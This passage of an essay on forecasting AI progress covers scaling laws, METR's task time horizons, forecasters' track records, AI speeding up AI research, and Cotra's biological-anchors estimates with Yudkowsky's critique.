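In another task, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones because they were more inclined to judge the bet by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed this decline, so anyone extending the trend would have wrongly expected it to do worse still.

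### Which abilities come with a lower loss

Kaplan's team had already pointed out that a smooth fall in loss may hide large changes in what a model can do, just as smooth economic growth doesn't show which inventions are behind it. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues later split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

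In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) counted how often task scores follow a predictable curve. For 46 tasks from an earlier study, they checked whether the score lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others, as models grew, scores got worse, improved and then declined, showed no trend, were too scattered to use, or stayed near zero and then improved suddenly.

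Small changes in method could also change the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The groups' methods differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even change which of two training datasets looked better.

The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks and is not a general success rate for forecasting. A sudden rise counts as a failure in this figure, even if an S-shaped curve would fit it. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may solve the problem.

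Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried one such technique at Apple. The usual method first forecasts the loss and then converts it into a test score, so errors in the first step carry over into the second. They skipped the loss and fitted the share of correct answers, Q, directly to the training computing:

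−ln Q = A / C^α

This curve is S-shaped. Suppose that using ten times as much computing power halves the right-hand side, which is equivalent to taking the square root of Q. With each tenfold increase, a model that starts at 6 per cent rises to 25, 50, 71, 84 and then 92 per cent. The same formula produces all six scores, but someone who saw only the first two might report a sudden breakthrough.

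Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted the formula on smaller runs and forecast scores on 12 tests for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on science questions to 5.6 points on school mathematics problems. This is a good result, though the extrapolation was short. They left out scores within five points of random guessing because those were too noisy, so their forecasts, like OpenAI's, apply only once models have begun to show the ability being tested.

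Other researchers stopped looking for a single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learned to forecast scores from the training histories of published models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it worked on families of models that were not in its training data. Models with similar computing budgets get very different scores, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score a developer can reasonably hope to reach with a given budget. That is often the more useful estimate for forecasting the best model of a given year.

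### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

The curves so far describe the first stage of training. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Patel told Sutskever that he knew of no clean curve for such methods, but Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had proposed one a month earlier:

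R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on mathematics problems and extended it to 100,000. The results stayed close to the forecast, but the forecast covered only a doubling of computing, far less than OpenAI's factor of 10,000.

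The ceiling, A, also depended on the recipe. When the team did one part of the calculation with more precise arithmetic, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. With some recipes, the model learned quickly at first but levelled off lower than it did with slower recipes. A forecaster who extended the old recipe's curve would have been too pessimistic about reinforcement learning, even though the forecast was right for that recipe, because someone was about to find a better one. The official solar forecasts were also too pessimistic.

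Progress on one kind of problem is also a poor predictor of progress on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. When they used the early part of a training run to forecast the rest, the reliability of their forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

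In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind forecast performance across a hundredfold increase in computing power, but for small networks playing two video games, not for language models. The average game score did not extrapolate well, and they succeeded only after switching to a version of the Elo ratings used in chess. The rating rose by a steady 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for every tenfold increase in computing power. In one game, the best network size at first shrank as computing power grew. Zheng and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a scaling law for every possible task.

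Developers can also use extra computing power while a model is answering, for example by letting it try a problem k times and counting a success if any attempt works. Krajewski's team found that the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of k, and falls faster for models with more training. They fitted a formula to smaller models making up to 32 attempts at programming problems. On larger models or more attempts, the formula's average error was 2.8 percentage points. This scoring method assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right, which is easy for a program with tests but not for a legal opinion. The formula does not cover a model that uses the extra computing power on one long chain of reasoning.

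### Why loss might follow a power law

One of several explanations for the curves accounts for both smooth loss and sudden abilities. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network learns separate skills, starting with those needed most often in the training text. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², then after the network has learned the first n skills, the error due to the missing ones is roughly proportional to 1/n. The network may learn each skill abruptly, but each one removes only a small part of the total error, so the average error falls along a power law. Michaud and colleagues found tentative signs of such a pattern in real language models.

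Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) explain in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a language model has to represent far more features of text than it has dimensions to store them in, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. The interference, and therefore the loss, is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Four families of published models matched this prediction.

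The most exact theory comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, who work out how fast loss falls with more text:

1. Tokens that are n places apart are statistically related, and the relation weakens in proportion to n^(−β).
2. In a sample of P tokens, chance variation hides any relation weaker than about 1/√P. The model can therefore use earlier tokens only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
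3. Seeing n earlier tokens leaves some avoidable uncertainty about the next one, and this shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ).
4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3, the loss above its floor falls in proportion to P^(−γ/(2β)).

Both β and γ are properties of the text, so the theory can predict the loss curve without being fitted to it. Its predictions matched the loss curves of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues had to use trained models to estimate γ, so the test was not wholly independent of training. They also assume that the network quickly learns to use whatever lies within reach, an assumption they expect to fail for some kinds of network.

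These theories disagree about where the power law comes from. Michaud's team attributes it to how often each skill is needed in text, while Liu's team attributes it mainly to the geometry of the neural network. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions the popular idea that the loss follows a power law simply because the data does. Cagnetta's team cites experiments on random walks through networks of points, where the loss followed a power law although the data had no obvious one.

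OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss by 2023, yet Cagnetta's team wrote in 2026 that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text. A forecaster therefore needed neither a theory of the curve nor a list of what the model would learn. The first premise of the argument from missing blueprints is false for this kind of level forecast.

A complete theory would still be valuable because it might show where the curve will bend. But it would not be a blueprint in the sceptics' sense, because a theory of average error is not a design for particular abilities. Even if Michaud's account is right, forecasting when a model will learn to check a proof would require a list of the skills involved and how often the training text requires each one, and nobody has such a list.

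## AI capabilities in 2025 and 2026: forecasts checked against results

A forecast of training loss does not show what a model will be able to do. METR, a research non-profit, measures ability more directly. Its staff look for the longest tasks that an AI system can usually complete, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. They published their first graph of the results in March 2025, and forecasters have argued over how to extend it ever since.

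### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the staff work it out:

1. They choose self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as right or wrong.
2. They pay professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where they have no reliable times, they use an estimate.
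3. They run each AI system on every task several times.
4. They fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task.

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, give the curve in a form equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the system's horizon, and β how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

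The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A system also doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

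In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It forecast that within five years AI systems could automate "many software tasks that currently take humans a month". METR extrapolated this trend from horizons and release dates alone, without using any information about how the models work.

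### How the trend continued

These are METR's estimates from early 2026:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Extending the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of three to four hours a year later, about a third of what Opus 4.6 achieved. METR said in March 2025 that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months since 2024. Doubling every four months gives eight hours, which is much closer, but the evidence for that rate then came from only six models.

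Some of the figures changed because METR revised its test. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

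The choice among these rates matters a great deal to anyone who wants a date. If a working month is 167 hours, a model with a one-hour horizon has to improve 167-fold, and the wait is

doubling time × log₂(167)

or about 7.4 doublings. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the three revised rates give these dates:

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2029 |
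| Since 2023 | 131 days | October 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | December 2026 |

All three dates fall within METR's five years. Checking them is harder, because the test is running out of difficult tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. People had timed only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote it up, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially.

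METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the timings could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that large is about 1.2 doublings, so at 89 days per doubling it would move a predicted date by only about three and a half months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would be a more serious problem because it would distort the growth rate too.

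The doublings may also represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) used the successes and failures of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result means that the models of 2023 and 2024 gained less ability than the graph suggests.

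### The Wharton curve

Ge and colleagues, who work at Pennsylvania's business school, Wharton, and its computer science department, argued in February 2026 that the data supported a levelling-off just as well. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and then flattens:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, σ is the standard S-curve running from 0 to 1, δ₁ and δ₂ set its steepness and position, and γ is the ceiling. In the best fit, the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

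A curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of just over an hour and a half on METR's original scale, so the fit implied a ceiling of three to four hours. The most recent model in the fit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of just under three hours.

METR had already measured a model above that ceiling. In December 2025, it added Claude Opus 4.5 with an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though the margin of error ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the Wharton paper, METR added Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times the implied ceiling.

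The Wharton fit failed partly because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes rather than in percentages. A ten-minute error is enormous for GPT-2 and trivial for GPT-5, but their method weighted both equally, so models released before 2024 had almost no influence on the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models full weight.

METR considered a sigmoid in its March 2025 study and, according to Ge and colleagues, estimated an inflection point far in the future. METR calls a sigmoid a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the start of a sigmoid looks like an exponential and gives little information about the ceiling. For example, two sigmoids could both start at one hour and initially double every four months, but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours. After a year they would have reached 7.5 and 7.9 hours. METR's revised margin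 of error for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours, which is far too wide to tell such curves apart.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gave the Wharton paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of the official solar forecasts. He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens but sees no reason why it should do so at the moment somebody analyses it. He argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model the causes of progress or explain why they reject a rule of thumb such as Lindy's law. This is fair, though all three of his entries are cases in which the trend continued, and some trends, such as the growth of fusion's triple product, have stopped.

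Ge and colleagues presented their single sigmoid to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not as a rigorous forecast. Their second fit made a better argument. They suggested that the recent gains came from a separate invention, training models to reason through a problem in writing before they answer, so they modeled the horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first passed its inflection point in November 2024 and the second was due to pass its own in June 2026. The projections stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

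This view is correct that anyone who extends METR's line is relying on inventions that nobody can yet describe. It is a milder version of the argument from missing blueprints. People who extended the curves for chips and solar panels also relied on such inventions, and their forecasts held for decades. METR's November results suggest that the AI trend was still holding some months after July, but they do not show how long it will continue.

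### Forecasters' scores

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, as was the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18.

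Many of the forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competition programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
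| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 per cent time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, but both were still far too low. The forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

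Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and AI experts put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

Todd attributes his errors to the difficulty of choosing between two trends. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between what the old and new rates implied. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, for example, fell between the two trends. GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. Doubling every 196 days would have raised that to about two and a half hours by the end of 2026, close to what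 most forecasters expected. Doubling every 109 days, METR's estimate at the time for models since 2024, would have raised it to nearly 11 hours.

He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A score that starts at 1 per cent is still only 8 per cent after three doublings, but reaches 64 per cent after six.

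The scoring is tilted against cautious forecasters because, by October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, for example, may still prove too high. The questions also overlap, since one improvement in training can raise scores in both mathematics and programming. Neither point is enough to explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, where Todd had not expected a score of 97 per cent until 2030.

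### The record of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on birds and brains, and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It described, with unusual precision, AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence following soon after. The team considered this the single most likely course of events, but their median date was later.

The scenario's early forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread from the summer of 2025, readers compared them with new results. The scenario forecast a score of 85 per cent by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best model had reached only about 75 per cent. One of the scenario's curves also showed an 80 per cent time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. One reader thought this impossible because GPT-5 had reached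 only 25 minutes, and the best model of December 2025 managed about 55 minutes.

*AI 2027* underestimated how fast AI companies' earnings would grow. It had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd cites an estimate by the scenario's own publisher that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described, or 13 to 16 months of the story in 18 months of real time. That makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. Its most important claims, about what happens once AI does the research, are for 2027 and later.

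### Famous mathematics problems and ARC-AGI-3

The forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future AI milestones. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

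These forecasts covered the whole class of problems rather than the Riemann hypothesis in particular, but they are a good test of forecasting without a blueprint because nobody knew a route to a proof. As with MacIntyre's wheel, anyone who could have described the proof in detail would already have had it. The argument from missing blueprints implies that such forecasts will be unreliable, and most of them were. Nearly everyone expected a long wait, though the argument gives no reason to expect one.

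Todd thinks he underestimated how quickly FrontierMath scores would rise and expected too wide a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A better forecast of the scores would have shortened his estimate, though he could not have used it to predict which famous problem would be solved first. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One correct forecast among so many is weak evidence that Schmidt had a good method.

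Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test puts a player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A trend line drawn in March would have been almost useless, because the scores were too close to zero to show a trend. OpenAI's method for predicting GPT-4's programming ability had the same limitation. Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, also started near zero. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached 95.8 per cent.

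A forecast of a test score has to specify the setup as well as the test. The same model scored 70.3 per cent and 100 per cent in the same month with different software around it, so a prediction of "90 per cent by the end of 2026" would have been right or wrong depending on which software was used.

### Does the curve measure intelligence?

Critics of these graphs often object that a test score is not intelligence, and METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, whereas most jobs involve other people, vague aims and knowledge built up over months. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. AI systems did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

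METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The likely reason, as Newsroom America explains, is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

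Hong (2026) describes a similar check in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of test results.

The largest reported gap between forecasts and results comes from data on work inside OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with horizons estimated by extending METR's measurements. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as either company's figure. Naam's estimates convert scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's units, which may account for some of the gap. Real workloads may also include requests that nobody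 could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses.

A gap of this kind can delay a forecast without making it wrong about the trend. If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter than test horizons but doubled at the same rate, they would lag by five doublings, or about 15 months at 89 days per doubling. METR found similar exponential trends, at different levels, in several fields outside software. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations. Four months is too short a period to show whether this slower growth will last, but if it does, real work will fall further behind the test and no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

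The objection applies to people who treat the horizon as a measure of general intelligence and use it to predict when AI will reach human level. They need to know what horizon corresponds to a whole job, and METR has not measured that. The objection does not make METR's extrapolation wrong, because that was a forecast of success on a defined kind of task, and progress has been faster than it predicted.

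### When AI speeds up AI research

Popper warned that a trend may change when the conditions behind it change. Those conditions may now be changing, because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent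 of the current speed-up.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. As with the ideas that Sutskever would not discuss, readers have to decide how much weight to give evidence they cannot see. The published figures alone support a speed-up, but with much less certainty.

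METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports further evidence from a pilot study run in public. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had a clear numerical goal, and AI does best at that kind of work.

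Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of overall progress would require. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose that each contributes one unit a year. To raise the total from two units to four without adding computing power any faster, researchers have to get three units from better methods, so the methods must improve three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their rate of discovery is proportional to

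√(labour × computing power for experiments)

then tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because easy ideas get used up faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The agreement is interesting, but the calculation depends heavily on the assumed square root, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

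Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Like Altman's "few thousand days", her extrapolation depends on what level of capability counts as superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the current speed-up several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, because it is already better at the work than he had thought and is improving faster. He sees only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. That depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces more discoveries, which lead to better AI. The doubling at Anthropic shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not stopped the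 loop so far, but the shortage could still stop it later.

The speed-up could also fade for the reason Ge and colleagues gave, if reinforcement learning was a single large gain and nothing comparable follows. A forecaster can allow for both possibilities by widening the range. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so if the pace at Anthropic holds, the next twelve months will bring between 16 and 36 months of progress at the old rate.

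## Human-level AI: methods that do without a design

METR's graph alone gives no date for human-level AI. Some forecasters have tried to estimate one by other means, also without a design. Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Tom Davidson counted the years in which researchers had tried and failed to build it. Scott Alexander considered only how long the current trend had lasted.

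### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a 169-page forecast. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". The subject was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method runs as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
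2. Estimate how quickly better methods will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how quickly the largest training runs will grow, as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more.
4. Find the year in which the largest affordable run is large enough.

Without a design to supply the figure for step 1, Cotra used comparisons with nature, which she called biological anchors. One is the computation that a human brain performs as a person grows up. Another, far larger, is the computation that the nervous systems of all animals performed during evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Estimates for training a neural network about as large as a brain fall between these two, and depend on how far ahead the network must learn to plan, from seconds to years.

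According to Epoch AI, Cotra divided 90 per cent of her confidence among the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports her estimates as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

A simplified version of the calculation shows what drives the date. Let G be the number of times larger a training run has to become, and g the factor by which effective computing grows each year. Effective computing is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. The wait in years is then

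t = log G / log g

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's anchors imply that training human-level AI would take roughly a trillion times as many. If effective computing grows 3.6-fold a year, reaching that level would take 21.6 years, which gives 2042. Cotra's median was ten years later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive.

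If the brain comparison is wrong by a factor of 1,000, this date changes by only five or six years. The method can therefore work with a poor answer to step 1, as long as the system people eventually build uses computing power roughly as assumed in the anchors.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected that assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote it as a series of imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, worked out when a supercomputer would match that speed, and forecast human-level AI for about 2010. A supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

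Yudkowsky explains the failure by saying that the date depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Yudkowsky adds that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He thinks matching a brain's computation is an equally poor guide, and looks better only because people know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy.

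Cotra accounted for advances in knowledge by assuming that better methods would halve the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubted that a constant rate of improvement could capture the effect of new ideas. As he understood her rate, it implied that programmers using the techniques of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program that needed only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, which beat leading professionals a decade later. He expected human-level AI to be built by "some route that you don't know how to take", at least if building it took until 2040.

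Yudkowsky makes this argument from missing blueprints but, unusually, concludes that an estimate that assumes today's methods is more likely to be too late than too early. His reason is that people rarely lose knowledge, so the cheapest known way to build an AI system tends to get cheaper. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and he was confident that it would come eventually because brains show that it is possible. He was less confident about dates because he had been wrong before. In 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic date for AI to surpass humanity.

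Cotra had partly anticipated the objection in her report. She argued that by the time developers can afford a very wasteful method, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. On this reading, her dates are roughly the latest that human-level AI would arrive, and an unknown method could only make it arrive sooner.

The reply works if the wasteful method would succeed at all, and Yudkowsky doubted that too. He suspected that GPT-3's design would level off not far above GPT-3's abilities, however much developers scaled it up. Nobody has tested exactly that, because developers added reinforcement learning and made other changes as they scaled up. The upper limit therefore still depends on a claim about what a design can do, though a weaker claim than a blueprint would support.

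Cotra's defenders also thought Yudkowsky was too hard on Moravec. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 was 20 years early. That is a large error, but much smaller than the error of people who thought the question wasn't worth asking.

### Which inputs proved wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) revisited the forecast in February 2026. He thought its median was no longer plausible and asked which inputs were responsible. His answer relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked both the forecast and Davidson's later version of it against Epoch AI's data.

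Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. She didn't account for companies training their models for longer, which made physical computing grow 3.6-fold a year instead of about 2.8-fold. Her largest error was in the efficiency of methods, which improved threefold a year when she had expected 1.3-fold. Together, the growth in physical computing and the gains in efficiency made effective computing grow 10.7-fold a year.

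| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth of effective computing | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Physical computing | 4.7 | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Efficiency of methods | 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's fuller model, it gave 2030.

Cotra took her efficiency rate mainly from a study of image recognition. According to the study, researchers in 2019 could match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, with a forty-fourth of the computation, so the computation required had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not aim at it directly, as they could at an image test. Without that adjustment, efficiency would still have risen only about 1.7-fold a year. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and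 hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this rate than on any other input.

This mistake had little to do with a missing blueprint. The methods existed, and better data on them would have improved the forecast.

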